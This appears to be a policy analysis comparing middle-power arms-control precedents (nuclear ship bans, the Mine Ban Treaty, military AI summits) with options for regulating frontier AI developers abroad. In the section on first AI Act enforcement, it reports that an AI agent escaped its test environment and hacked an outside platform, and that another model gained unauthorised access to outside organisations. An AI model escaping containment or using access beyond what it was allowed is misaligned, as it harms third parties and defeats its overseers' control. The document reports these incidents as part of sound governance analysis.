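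New Zealand, Denmark and Japan are fairly comparable on port visits, because all three were American allies facing the same policy at about the same time. But New Zealand was far from any likely war, while Denmark and Japan were close to the Soviet Union and had more to lose. Denmark's policy was also easier for Washington to accept, because it applied only in peacetime and allowed nuclear-powered ships. So New Zealand's modest losses don't show that Denmark or Japan could have refused and lost as little.

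Hansen's note is a weaker comparison because it was more secret consent than ambiguity. The public knew of a clear ban, but not that the prime minister had privately agreed not to apply it in Greenland.

It is less clear who reduced the nuclear danger. The United States removed tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships by 1992. The Nuclear Information Project suggests that disputes in New Zealand, Denmark, Japan and elsewhere had persuaded some American officials that port visits caused too much political trouble. The end of the Cold War probably mattered more. If the disputes did help, the credit belongs to New Zealand's refusal and to the Danish opposition parties that demanded clarity, rather than to the governments that kept quiet.

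### How much applies to AI

The case for deterrence by doubt applies poorly to AI. A middle power has no frontier model of its own, so it can hardly deter anyone by keeping them unsure what its models can do. The United States and China could try, but AI doesn't meet an important condition of Baliga and Sjöström's model, which leaves out most of the benefits of weapons apart from defence. Baliga and Sjöström acknowledge that ambiguity would break down if some of those benefits were large enough. Companies and governments build advanced AI mainly because it is useful, so doubt about a rival's progress is unlikely to make them build less and may well make them build faster.

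Agreements to restrain AI need assurance instead. If the United States and China each promised not to train a certain kind of model, each would want evidence that the other was complying, and vague wording would give them nothing to check. Coe and Vaynman expect cyber weapons to be harder to limit than warships because cyber weapons are difficult to distinguish from civilian technology. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) describe a related dilemma in which states want to restrict a technology's military uses without losing its civilian ones. A data centre is easy to see, but its chips can run a permitted service or train a banned model. An inspector who looked closely enough to tell the difference might also learn valuable secrets about the model's design.

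Proposals for verifying AI agreements try to reduce this problem, and Tran suggests that a trusted third country might help. Coe and Vaynman warn that such a monitor works only if both sides trust it to report cheating and to keep everything else secret. Many countries would struggle to convince both sides that they could keep those secrets, since American intelligence penetrated even the UN's inspection teams in Iraq. China might also doubt the independence of a close American ally such as Britain.

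A middle power that hints it might block a dangerous model could fall into Sagan's trap, because it would have to act or lose credibility if such a model appeared. But blocking a model is far less terrible than using a nuclear weapon, so a hint that later forces a reluctant minister to act may be an advantage. The larger danger, like the one Bush's memoirs created, is that developers learn a government was bluffing and discount its next warning.

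The port visits are the closest parallel to AI safety policy. Like Denmark, a middle power may have a public safety policy but depend on an American supplier that can decline to answer questions. Britain's institute tests the models that companies choose to submit, and South Korean officials believed that no existing model met all three tests in their law. There is no evidence that either government has knowingly tolerated a breach, as Denmark and Japan did. But both could be tempted to avoid examining models closely, because finding one dangerous would force them to choose between their policy and their access to American models.

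New Zealand kept its ban on nuclear-armed ships by judging for itself whether a visiting ship carried nuclear weapons, rather than requiring the ship's government to disclose this. This would be harder with AI, because officials could look up which weapons a destroyer was built to carry, but they can't judge an unreleased model unless its developer lets them test it.

If one country's ban on an American model seemed likely to spread, Washington might also retaliate to discourage others, as it did in 1985. Leslie Gelb, a former American official, wrote at the time that unless the United States was firm with its allies over ship visits, "one will run away and then the next". New Zealand's trade survived its dispute, but a country that lost access to frontier models would lose something that its businesses and cyber defenders use every day. But AI companies want foreign customers, and might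 accept more questions than the US Navy did.

Silence is also likely to fail sooner with AI. Denmark and Japan could keep their arrangements hidden for decades because almost nobody outside the governments involved could find out what was in the ships or on the base. But once a company releases a model, independent researchers can test it and may discover within weeks what a government preferred not to ask about.

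## Treaties made without the great powers

New Zealand enforced its nuclear ban alone, but in 1997 a large group of countries agreed to ban antipersonnel mines, which the United States, Russia and China all wanted to keep. The Mine Ban Treaty is the best case for explicit commitments by middle powers because it is binding and precise, and most countries have joined it. But five members have left since December 2025, and Ukraine has declared the treaty suspended, which the treaty does not allow.

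### How Canada got a treaty in fourteen months

Antipersonnel mines explode when a person steps on them or comes close. Governments first tried to control them through a UN convention on inhumane weapons. Its members decided by consensus, so any country that wanted to keep its mines could block a ban. In May 1996 the members agreed only on restrictions, which let armies keep laying mines if they fenced and marked the minefield or if the mines disabled themselves after a time.

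That October, Canada invited governments that favoured a ban to a conference in Ottawa. The foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, closed it by asking them to come back in December 1997 to sign a treaty they had not yet negotiated. He had not cleared this deadline with Canada's allies, and some of them were annoyed.

The organisers then made the text hard to weaken. A government had to endorse the aim of a total ban before it could take full part in the final talks, in Oslo in September 1997. A two-thirds majority could adopt the text over the objections of the rest. The United States joined the talks late and wanted to keep mines in South Korea, exempt the antipersonnel mines that it packed with some anti-tank mines, delay the main duties for nine years, and let a country under attack withdraw. The other governments refused, so the United States did not sign. Russia and China also stayed out.

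In December, 122 governments signed the treaty. It took effect on 1 March 1999, according to the Arms Control Association's *Biden Reverts to Obama-Era Landmines Policy*. Its members promised "never under any circumstances" to use antipersonnel mines, and could not attach reservations. They also had to stop making, storing and transferring mines, destroy their stockpiles within four years and clear their mined land within ten, according to ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025*, the annual report of the campaign against landmines.

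No court enforces these commitments. Members report on their own progress, and the campaigners check them. They can do so because the wording is exact, such as the requirement that a country have no stockpile after four years.

### What members gave up

Members of the Mine Ban Treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and about thirty have finished clearing their land. More than 50 countries once made antipersonnel mines, but before the recent withdrawals from the treaty, only about a dozen still made them or kept the option open. Some of the old stock was probably due for scrapping anyway. Even so, this is an unusually large change in behaviour for an agreement with so many members, and it happened without some of the countries that own the most mines. South Korea and Singapore, which campaigners have long listed as producers, never joined either.

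Membership of the Mine Ban Treaty peaked at 166 states in 2025. Five states have since left and Lebanon has joined, leaving 162 members according to *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026), a summary by the mine-clearance charity MAG. The treaty had the same number of members at the end of 2014.

The casualty figures are harder to interpret because they include people hurt by other unexploded weapons and rise and fall with wars. Monitors recorded 3,678 casualties in 2014 and 8,605 in 2016, an increase caused mainly by fighting in Afghanistan, Libya, Ukraine and Yemen, according to Peace Science Digest's *Influencing Armed Nonstate Actors to Comply with Humanitarian Norms*. In 2025 there were at least 6,929 casualties, a tenth more than the year before, and 84% of them were civilians.

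*Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reported 1,891 casualties in Myanmar and 1,602 in Syria in 2025. The two countries accounted for half the world's total, and neither belongs to the treaty. The rise is therefore poor evidence that the treaty fails its members, but it shows that a ban can do little for people whose government has not joined.

### Did signing change anyone's behaviour?

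Members of the Mine Ban Treaty mostly don't use mines, perhaps because the countries that signed had no use for them. *International Conventions and Non-State Actors*, by Gleditsch, Hug and colleagues, tested this with data up to 2009 from countries where the humanitarian organisation Geneva Call had worked with armed groups. Governments that had signed were less likely to use mines. But this difference disappeared once the analysis accounted for which governments chose to sign, because those that had used mines before were less likely to sign and more likely to use them again.

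This seriously challenges the treaty's reputation, but the evidence comes from hard cases. Geneva Call tends to work where armed groups use mines, so governments there have more military reason to want them. The study can't rule out that the treaty mattered more for members at peace, which destroyed most of the 55 million mines.

The study also found, more encouragingly for supporters of explicit commitments, that governments used mines less when more countries had ratified the treaty. Peace Science Digest attributes this to the greater damage to a government's reputation from using a weapon that most of the world has banned. But ratifications grew steadily over these years, so anything else that turned governments against mines in the same period could have produced the same pattern.

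Rebel groups can't join treaties, so Geneva Call asks them to sign a parallel promise that allows it to send missions to verify their conduct. Researchers found that groups became less likely to use mines after signing, even when accounting for differences between groups that signed and groups that didn't. AI companies can't join treaties either, but the pledge they made at Seoul didn't provide for verification visits.

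#### The American record

Bower's *Norms Without the Great Powers* makes the boldest claim for the Mine Ban Treaty, that it changed the behaviour even of military powers that refused to join, including the United States. Considerable evidence supports this. CNA's *The Work of the Mine Ban Treaty Is Unfinished* (2024) notes that the United States stopped making antipersonnel mines in 1997 and has used them only once since 1991, in Afghanistan. The United States has also given more money than any other country to clear mines abroad.

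The dates weaken the claim. The United States last used landmines on a large scale six years before the treaty. Its halt to exports also came first, as it had lasted 32 years when it ended in 2024, according to an issue brief from the Quaker lobbying group FCNL (2021, since updated). Public anger about landmines may have caused both the treaty and the American restraint.

American restraint on landmines has also been unstable. The Stimson Center's *Biden's Disturbing Legacy on Landmines* describes how President Obama limited American use to the Korean peninsula in 2014 and the Trump administration lifted the limit in January 2020. President Biden restored it in 2022, then sent mines to Ukraine two years later. On 2 December 2025 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered a new policy without geographic limits. He called mines a "force multiplier", according to the Daily Herald's *Hegseth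 reverses land mine policy to allow use of controversial weapon*.

CNA argues that the 2020 reversal was easy because the United States had never joined the treaty. That is plausible, since a president can change a policy alone, whereas withdrawing from a treaty takes notice and usually a parliamentary vote. But five members have now shown that a determined government can complete those steps in less than a year.

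### Five withdrawals and a suspension

In March 2025 the ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty, and Finland's prime minister followed in April. All five countries gave the required six months' formal notice that summer. The three Baltic states left in December, and Finland and Poland early in 2026. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) describes this as the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. All five border Russia and cited its invasion of Ukraine as their reason for leaving.

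Now that Finland is free to acquire mines again, its armed forces want to buy a million from Finnish companies for about €100 million, or roughly €100 each, with production to start in 2028, according to Demokraatti's *Puolustusvoimat* (2026). The new mines would replace the roughly one million that Finland destroyed after joining the treaty in 2012.

Ukraine could not take the same route, because a member that is at war when its six-month notice period ends remains bound until the war is over. In July 2025 Ukraine announced that it would "suspend the operation" of the treaty, although the treaty has no provision for suspension. Ukraine was already many years past its deadline to destroy its stockpile. *Global landmine casualties hit a five-year high, driven by Myanmar, Syria* (Dominican Republic Post, 2026) reports that the Landmine Monitor has since found that Ukraine has been using mines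 and that Russia has been using them on a wide scale.

The other members responded mildly. At their December 2025 meeting, they rejected Ukraine's suspension and expressed "regret" over the withdrawals. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that this wording was too weak.

#### Lithuania and cluster munitions

Lithuania had already left another treaty, the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans weapons that scatter many small bombs. Some of these bombs fail to explode and then act like mines. Norway led the negotiations, again outside the consensus forum and without the United States, Russia or China. Lithuania's parliament voted to leave in July 2024, and in March 2025 it became the first country to withdraw. The Baltic and Polish ministers made their recommendation on landmines the same month. This exit may have made the next five easier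 to defend, although fear of Russia could explain them all.

### Did precision drive them out?

A vaguer treaty would probably have kept all six countries. If members had promised to limit mines "as appropriate", Finland could have ordered its million mines and stayed. The UN restrictions of 1996 suggest roughly how little such a treaty would have achieved. The United States, Russia and China all accepted them, as did the five countries that have left the Mine Ban Treaty, and Russia has mined large parts of Ukraine without having to withdraw. The Mine Ban Treaty's exact wording made the change of policy more visible, because a government that wanted mines again had to either leave or break the rules publicly.

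The rule against leaving during a war may also have made exit more likely in one respect, because a country that fears an invasion has to leave beforehand. Suppose membership is worth 3 to a country, mines would be worth 50 to it in a war, and it puts the chance of war at 5%. Staying is worth 3 − 0.05 × 50 = 0.5, so it stays. If the chance rises to 10%, staying is worth 3 − 0.10 × 50 = −2, so it does better to leave now. If it could leave on the first day of a war, it would have less reason to leave early.

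This fits the dates fairly well. The five countries joined between 2003 and 2012, when an attack seemed unlikely, and left after Russia had invaded a neighbour. The negotiators in Oslo had a good reason for the rule, because a ban that lapses when a war starts protects few people. They may have accepted the risk of early exits to hold members like Ukraine to their promise, but Ukraine has not been held to it.

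Lithuania's withdrawal from the cluster munitions convention suggests that flexible terms don't reliably prevent exits either. The convention lets members fight alongside allies that use the banned weapons, the concession that mattered most to NATO members. The security threat therefore explains the withdrawals better than the wording does, and the wartime rule probably explains some of their timing.

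### The military AI summits

Middle powers have tried the opposite approach to the military use of AI. The Netherlands began a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in 2023. They are separate from the AI safety summits, although South Korea hosted one of each in Seoul in 2024.

| Summit | Text | Endorsers | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
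| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | About 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 | No | No |

None of the texts is binding, and they contain little that a law-abiding army would reject. They typically call on armed forces to use AI in line with the laws of war, as Horowitz and Kahn note in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*. The Seoul text added that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The 2026 version calls for legal compliance, continued human involvement and help for countries with less expertise, according to Ariga's *Racing Ahead, Falling Apart* (2026).

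Only 35 of the 85 states at A Coruña endorsed the principles, even though the terms were undemanding. Horowitz and Kahn think that governments unsure of their future relations with Washington hesitated to sign principles that Washington might oppose. Ariga agrees, and adds that states fear accepting limits that their rivals don't accept. American policy had also turned against such principles. The Pentagon wrote in its 2026 AI strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

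The New Delhi Declaration, from the same month, supports the first explanation. It was just as voluntary as the military text, but the United States and 89 other countries endorsed it. Vague wording did not preserve support for the military text once its topic had become awkward for American allies.

The Mine Ban Treaty has lost 3% of its members, while REAIM has lost about two-fifths of its endorsers. These figures overstate the difference in loyalty, because a government stays in a treaty unless it withdraws but must endorse again at each REAIM summit to stay on the list. A government that doesn't endorse again never has to explain why, and its earlier endorsement technically still stands. A middle-power government that expects its successors or allies to lose interest therefore has a good reason to prefer a treaty, whether or not the wording is exact.

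Horowitz and Kahn recommend that middle powers continue regardless of how much the great powers take part. The remaining 35 countries could share advice on testing and training, which would be useful to them even if nobody else joined.

### How far the landmine case applies to frontier AI

The 1997 Ottawa Treaty banned anti-personnel landmines even though the United States didn't join, so campaigners for AI treaties can cite it as evidence that middle powers needn't wait for US support. But AI differs from landmines in ways that mostly weaken the comparison.

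| | Antipersonnel mines in 1997 | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has it | Armies in much of the world | Developers in two countries |
| Value to the owner | Low for most armies | Very high, for business as well as defence |
| Victims | Thousands a year, with visible injuries | Hard to count, and the worst harms have not happened |
| What a rule covers | Any mine that a person sets off | Thresholds that go out of date |
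| What members gain if others stay out | Safer land at home | Little, because foreign models still reach them |

The last difference probably matters most. A country that clears its own minefields saves its own people's lives, whatever Russia does, so each new member of the mine ban treaty added some safety. A ban on dangerous AI training would not prevent any such training if the only countries that joined were ones that don't do it.

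Military value is the next largest problem. The Mine Ban Treaty held for a quarter of a century among countries that saw little use for mines, and began to lose members when some of them decided mines were useful. Frontier AI is already valuable to its owners, so a treaty that bound them would face from the start the kind of pressure to withdraw that Finland felt only after 2022.

Victims gave the campaign much of its force. Photographs of amputees made the harm easy to understand, and the cause was rarely in doubt. An AI model that helps somebody plan an attack may leave no such clear evidence of its role. A serious incident could change this quickly, but a treaty meant to prevent catastrophe can't depend on a catastrophe happening first.

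The negotiating method carries over better. Canada let supporters of a ban write the text, set a date for signing, and refused to grant exceptions to get the United States to join. It had signatures in fourteen months. The AI safety summits have invited nearly everyone, and after three years they have produced no agreed limit on any model. The twenty or so countries that backed the appeal by Finland and Norway for human control of AI would be an obvious group to start with. Finland joined in that appeal in the same year it left the Mine Ban Treaty, which suggests that governments judge each commitment by what it would stop them from doing. To improve safety, such a group would have to write rules for something its members do control, such as which models companies may sell to their citizens.

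## Whether middle-power law can reach AI developers abroad

A law on which models companies may sell affects a foreign developer only if the developer cares enough about the market to obey. It could instead leave, or ask its own government to press for a change in the law. If developers would nearly always do one of these, it would matter little whether middle powers wrote vague or explicit texts. The policy analyst Anton Leicht thinks middle powers are now in roughly this position.

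### Leicht's objection

In early 2026 Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, urged safety advocates to stop using middle powers as a lever on AI development in the United States and China. His argument runs as follows:

1. Rules for foreign technology companies work best when few people notice them. Officials can settle the details, and companies can build their compliance systems, before opposition forms.
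2. Politicians now watch both AI and the foreign regulation of American companies closely, so Washington will retaliate against any rule that becomes a burden.
3. Open attempts to control American developers from abroad make AI safety look like a foreign cause in the United States. In middle powers, they make its supporters seem careless of the national interest.
4. Safety advocates have limited money, staff and credibility, so they would achieve more by helping middle powers manage how people use AI.

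Leicht's example of quiet success is the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. One success is weak evidence for a general rule, and European lawmakers agreed on the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models in December 2023, when AI was already major news. Leicht's doubts, though, are mostly about enforcement. He thinks the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for these models is well designed, but that any developer who finds it too annoying "can quickly enlist the US administration". He also doubts that the chapter reveals much more about models than California's law does.

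He cites no case of Washington punishing a country over an AI safety rule. New Zealand's experience with nuclear ships suggests that such a threat can be real, but that the punishment may be lighter than governments fear.

The claim about reputations is harder to check. Leicht reports that American advocates often have to deny that they want to import European rules, but opponents of regulation might make this accusation whatever Europe did. He would have preferred to let European standards spread quietly, and thinks that announcing the strategy provoked resistance. This is partly an argument for ambiguity. Governments would say little about wanting to change what happens in California, but their technical rules would be exact, unlike summit declarations. It is probably too late for that, since everyone involved now understands the aim.

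Leicht wants middle powers to build defences against criminals and terrorists who use AI, and to prepare for lost jobs and tax revenue. Better cybersecurity protects a hospital wherever the attacker's model came from. But these defences do much less against loss of control, which can begin during a developer's own tests.

His argument about limited resources also applies better to campaigners than to governments. A small advocacy group may have to choose between lobbying for a testing law and working on cyber defence. A government can do both, although it still has to decide which disputes with Washington are worth having.

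### What twenty jurisdictions have put in writing

Schwab and colleagues studied what middle powers have written into their rules. They covered the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions, chosen partly for regional spread and partly for the languages their researchers could read. They divided laws, guidance, strategies and bills published by 30 July 2026 into separate provisions. For each provision, they recorded who had to act, how firm the wording was and whether the document was legally binding. When a completed search found nothing, they recorded that as a result.

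They found 382 provisions in 101 documents, covering four areas:

- **Risk assessment:** Fewer than a quarter of the provisions require anyone to send the results to a named authority.
- **Testing:** Only six of 136 provisions are in binding law. Most name a type of test but not what counts as passing.
- **Prohibitions and monitoring:** Of 127 prohibitions, 90 ban a use of AI and only 24 ban a capability. More than half don't specify how anyone would detect a breach.
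- **Incident reporting:** Only three of 27 provisions set both a deadline and a consequence for missing it.

Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions address at least three of these areas, though the paper's conclusion gives the number as fifteen. But only 85 provisions, or 22%, are in binding law. The EU has 26 of them and Brazil has 18, while half of the jurisdictions have none.

The study finds that only the EU binds developers to evaluate their models, but its detailed results also count Article 30 of South Korea's AI Basic Act as a testing duty that applies to the company that built the model. This difference has had little practical effect so far, because the Act seemed to cover no existing model when it took effect.

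#### The four countries

| Country | Binding rules | Testing of models | Reporting of serious incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 12 provisions, none on developers of general-purpose models | A government institute tests what companies submit | Guidance asks firms to have a procedure |
| South Korea | 8 provisions, including duties on developers | Duty in the AI Basic Act, for models above its threshold | Voluntary guidelines for financial companies |
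| Singapore | 3 of 13 documents are binding | Published methods that companies may use | Recommended, but with no threshold set |
| Canada | Very few | A government institute tests by agreement | None |

Britain has 44 provisions, one of the highest totals outside the EU, but all twelve binding ones are in laws on online safety and crime. South Korea has only 16, yet it is the only country in the sample to have written its own binding rules that both define advanced AI and place duties on the companies that build it. It was also consulting on a reporting duty for the most powerful models when the study closed.

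Singapore's only firm commitment on testing is a 2023 promise that the government will test frontier models itself. An expert told the researchers that Canada's voluntary code has little influence because the major frontier developers haven't signed it. The expert did not expect a general AI law, since the government's priority is to help companies sell AI products.

#### What the study can settle

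Schwab and colleagues conclude that these governments have already made the change Leicht recommends, because most of their rules concern how organisations buy, deploy and use AI. This describes the texts fairly, but it doesn't show that Leicht is right about leverage. A government might have no rules for developers because it fears Washington, wants investment or has never considered regulating them.

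The study's interviews offer a little evidence on motives, most of it pointing to domestic politics. Two experts from Chile expected the country's AI bill, which would bind developers, to go no further in its present form. One recalled that universities, companies and civil society had opposed it at public hearings, and both said the new government had not supported it. Neither Chile's case nor the Canadian expert's explanation involved American retaliation. Two countries are too few to rule out retaliation as a factor, and governments may avoid proposing laws they expect the US government to attack.

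The researchers recorded what each text requires, so they could not tell whether anyone obeys it. A Japanese expert explained that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", although Japan has no binding law in this area. The study also left out defence and national security, where governments may have unpublished rules on dangerous models. Because the researchers based their categories partly on the EU's AI Act, the EU was bound to do well. Their data ends three days before the EU could start enforcing its rules on general-purpose models, so the study can't show whether the strictest law in the sample works.

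### Would developers change a model everywhere?

An EU law would make people elsewhere safer if developers found it easier to follow one standard everywhere. This is known as the Brussels effect, and Schwab and colleagues describe a dispute over whether it applies to AI.

Christoph (2026) argues that European AI law, unlike the GDPR, mostly doesn't change what companies do in other countries. To comply with the GDPR, companies had to rebuild their systems for storing and processing personal data, and then had little reason to keep a weaker system for other countries. An AI developer can sell the same model everywhere and change only the documents that come with it. European customers might get a full risk assessment, while customers elsewhere get the minimum that local law requires. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, because reducing their risks may eventually require changing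 the model itself.

Iradukunda (2025) argues that a company that signs the EU's code of practice will probably follow it everywhere, because the code's safety measures apply to the model and making a different model for each market would be expensive.

They disagree less than they seem to, because both accept that rules about documents can stay local while rules about training are likely to spread to other countries. But the training rules are also the most expensive to follow, which gives developers more reason to fight them.

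In an invented example, a safety report for European customers costs a developer 1 unit. Safer training costs 5 units if the developer uses one model worldwide, or 8 if it makes a separate model for Europe. Lobbying Washington costs 1 unit and gets a European rule dropped half the time. Leaving Europe would cost 20 units.

| EU rule | Comply in Europe only | Comply everywhere | Lobby first, comply if that fails |
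|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety report | 1 | More than 1 | 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 |
| Train the model more safely | 8 | 5 | 1 + 0.5 × 5 = 3.5 |

The developer publishes the report only in Europe and does not oppose the requirement. It lobbies against the training rule, as Leicht would predict. If the lobbying fails, it trains a safer model for everyone, so the rule still has an even chance of helping people outside Europe. If the chance of getting the rule dropped fell below 20%, lobbying would not be worth its cost. The rule's effect abroad therefore depends heavily on how firmly the EU responds to American pressure.

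The EU's rules are also less firm than they look. The code has the most detailed requirements for frontier models, but it binds only the companies that sign it. No official European technical standard exists for these models yet, and Iradukunda warns that the EU's AI Office, which oversees the rules, may have too few staff.

### The first enforcement of the AI Act

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Through the AI Office, it can demand information, test a model, and order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. It can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

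The first cases arose from two incidents during testing. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating both companies.

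According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

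As of 6 December, the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a spokesperson quoted in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bloomberg had reported two days earlier that formal investigations could open that month or in January.

The Act may not cover the incidents, because it exempts research and some lawyers argue that this exemption includes incidents during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Commission could still treat them as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Council of Europe's treaty has a similar exemption for research.

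The requests are weak evidence against Leicht's prediction. Two American companies answered questions from European officials who could fine them, and no summit declaration could have made them answer. But Leicht expected resistance only once enforcement became a real burden, and answering questions probably isn't one. A large fine or an order to change how a company evaluates its models would be a much better test of the prediction, especially if the Trump administration objected.

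Even if the EU succeeded, that would be little evidence that other middle powers could do the same alone. A developer might lose a large share of its revenue by leaving the EU's market, but South Korea's fines would hardly affect it.

### A coalition that would apply pressure

Other middle powers could try to gain leverage by acting together. In *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* (2025), the AI safety organisations Conjecture and ControlAI propose a binding agreement whose members would try to stop anyone from developing superintelligence. The agreement could start without the United States or China.

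Members would restrict trade in AI chips, software and services with countries outside the agreement. If a country continued dangerous AI research, they would impose heavier penalties in agreed steps, up to complete economic isolation. In extreme cases they could claim a right of self-defence. They would impose each penalty jointly so that no member faced retaliation alone. Staying out would do a country more economic harm as the coalition grew, and the hope is that the great powers would eventually join too.

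In *The Awareness Gap*, Leicht points out that the supply chain for AI chips is long and vulnerable, which gives middle powers some leverage. The Netherlands or the EU, for example, could restrict exports of chipmaking machines from the Dutch company ASML, a move he says desperate countries might make. He objects mainly to the consequences. In his later essay, he calls using this leverage "economically suicidal" and expects the United States to see the plan as an attempt to regulate American companies without the consent of American voters.

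#### Who would have to join

The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of both world economic output and world population. The EU, Japan, Britain, South Korea, Canada and Australia together produce well over 20% of the world's output but have less than 10% of its people. The coalition would need India, or several other populous countries such as Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria. India seems an unlikely early member because it belongs to Pax Silica, the American-led chip alliance.

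#### Why members might leave

Leicht also thinks the plan greatly rewards defection. Suppose a coalition of ten countries succeeds if at least eight stay in. Success is worth 10 to every country, including those that leave, and membership costs each country 4 in lost trade. If the other nine stay, a country gets 10 − 4 = 6 by staying and 10 by leaving. If Washington also offers it a trade deal worth 3, leaving is worth 13. But if three countries leave for this reason, the coalition fails, and the other seven each lose 4 in trade and get nothing in return.

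To prevent this, the remaining members would have to impose a penalty of more than 7 on any country that left. The proposed trade restrictions might do this in a large coalition, but a small one would have little trade to withhold. A heavy penalty for leaving would also make governments more reluctant to join. The entry threshold protects countries from taking on the burdens of membership before enough others have joined, but it does not stop members from leaving afterwards.

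The authors accept that timing is critical. If the great powers believed superintelligence was close, they might tolerate enormous losses to get it first, and economic isolation might not stop them. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, an earlier paper by the same authors, warned that middle powers will lose diplomatic influence if companies based in the superpowers automate large parts of the world's economy. Leicht also believes middle powers are getting weaker, but concludes that they should build up their economies before trying to influence anyone.

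The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, has a similar aim but proposes a coalition led by the United States and China in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). In a separate post, MIRI argues that such an agreement could work without every country joining, as long as its members controlled advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access. Middle powers control parts of the chip supply chain, but American companies dominate chip design and cloud computing, so this argument gives little support to a coalition without the United States.

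### Reaching developers through their customers

Governments can also put conditions on the organisations that buy AI, which carries much less risk of a trade war. Japan's 2026 guideline on buying generative AI requires suppliers to provide evidence of testing before a government body uses their system. Officials have to check the system again after a major update to the model. Foreign developers can refuse these terms, but then they can't sell to the Japanese government.

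Leicht distinguishes conditions like these, which require the same evidence from every supplier, from rules that favour domestic companies, which he opposes as a step towards protectionism. Schwab and colleagues found no rules favouring domestic companies in their sample. If several large economies asked for the same evidence, developers would have a stronger reason to produce it and might find it easiest to run the tests once for all of them.

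Financial regulators can also reach AI developers abroad through the companies they license. The Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates, for example, has issued guidance asking banks to arrange yearly outside reviews of their AI suppliers' cybersecurity. A bank that ignores the guidance risks its licence, even though the guidance isn't law.

These methods address only some of the risks. A bank can demand test results from its supplier, but it can't supervise the training of a frontier model. Existing reporting rules may also miss a serious failure, because they usually apply to events such as fraud, data breaches or service outages. If an AI agent escaped during testing but caused none of these, the escape might not have to be reported.

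## Conditional commitments and the proposed Manchester Compact

Governments often resist exact rules on AI because they fear being the only ones to follow them. A conditional commitment addresses this fear by stating exactly what a government must do but taking effect only when a specified event occurs, such as enough other states joining. This allows flexibility about when the obligations start or who has to take part.

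### Entry thresholds

A treaty with an entry threshold binds no state until a set number have ratified it. Suppose there are eight similar states. Joining lowers a state's payoff by 3, and each state that joins raises the payoff of all eight, including itself, by 1. If all eight join, each gains 8 − 3 = 5.

Without a threshold, all eight states stay out and get 0. A state that joins alone gets 1 − 3 = −2. Each later joiner also gives up 3 and adds only 1 to its own benefit.

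The choice changes if nothing binds until five states ratify.

| State deciding | If it joins | If it refuses | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First state, no threshold | 1 − 3 = −2 | 0 | Refuse |
| Fifth state, threshold of five | 5 − 3 = 2 | 0 | Join |
| Sixth state, threshold of five | 6 − 3 = 3 | 5 | Refuse |

The first four states risk nothing by ratifying, because the treaty binds them only if a fifth joins. The fifth gets 2 by joining and 0 by refusing. Once five have joined, however, the other states can still free ride. A sixth state gets 5 by staying out and only 3 by joining. Three states can therefore stay outside with 5 each while the five members get 2 each. Every state would rather be one of the three, and if too many hold out, the treaty never takes effect.

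A threshold of eight would end the free riding, because the last state would choose between 5 and 0. But it would also let any one state block the treaty. Penalizing each outsider by more than 2, for example through a trade restriction, would make joining the better choice without giving any state a veto.

Counting states works badly for AI agreements because states differ so much in AI capacity. The Council of Europe's convention needs only five ratifications to enter into force, and countries with no frontier developer could supply all of them. If negotiators counted computing power instead, any threshold above 25% would give the United States a veto, and any threshold above 85% would give China one too, because about 75% of the largest AI supercomputers' capacity is in the United States and 15% is in China.

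### If-then triggers

A treaty can also bind its members from the start but require action only after a specified event, such as a model failing a safety test. The companies' promise at Seoul had the same form. They agreed to halt if they couldn't keep a model's risks below a threshold.

Governments that disagree about the danger can still agree on triggers. Suppose that halting the largest training runs would cost each government 20 and, if the danger is real, prevent a loss of 100. A sceptical government puts the chance that the danger is real at 5%, and a worried one at 50%.

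| Rule | Value to the sceptical government | Value to the worried government |
|---|---|---|
| Halt now | 0.05 × 100 − 20 = −15 | 0.5 × 100 − 20 = 30 |
| Halt if a test finds the danger, and the test always works | 0.05 × (100 − 20) = 4 | 0.5 × (100 − 20) = 40 |
| The same, but the test misses half of real dangers | 0.5 × 4 = 2 | 0.5 × 40 = 20 |

If the test always works, both governments prefer the trigger to an immediate halt. If it misses half of real dangers, the sceptical government would still sign, but the worried one would rather halt now. A disagreement about triggers may therefore be about whether anyone can detect the danger in time. Britain's AI Security Institute is not confident that anyone can. In a November 2026 letter to Burnham, it described "significant limitations" in current safety methods and found no reliable proof that they would work for more powerful systems, according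 to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

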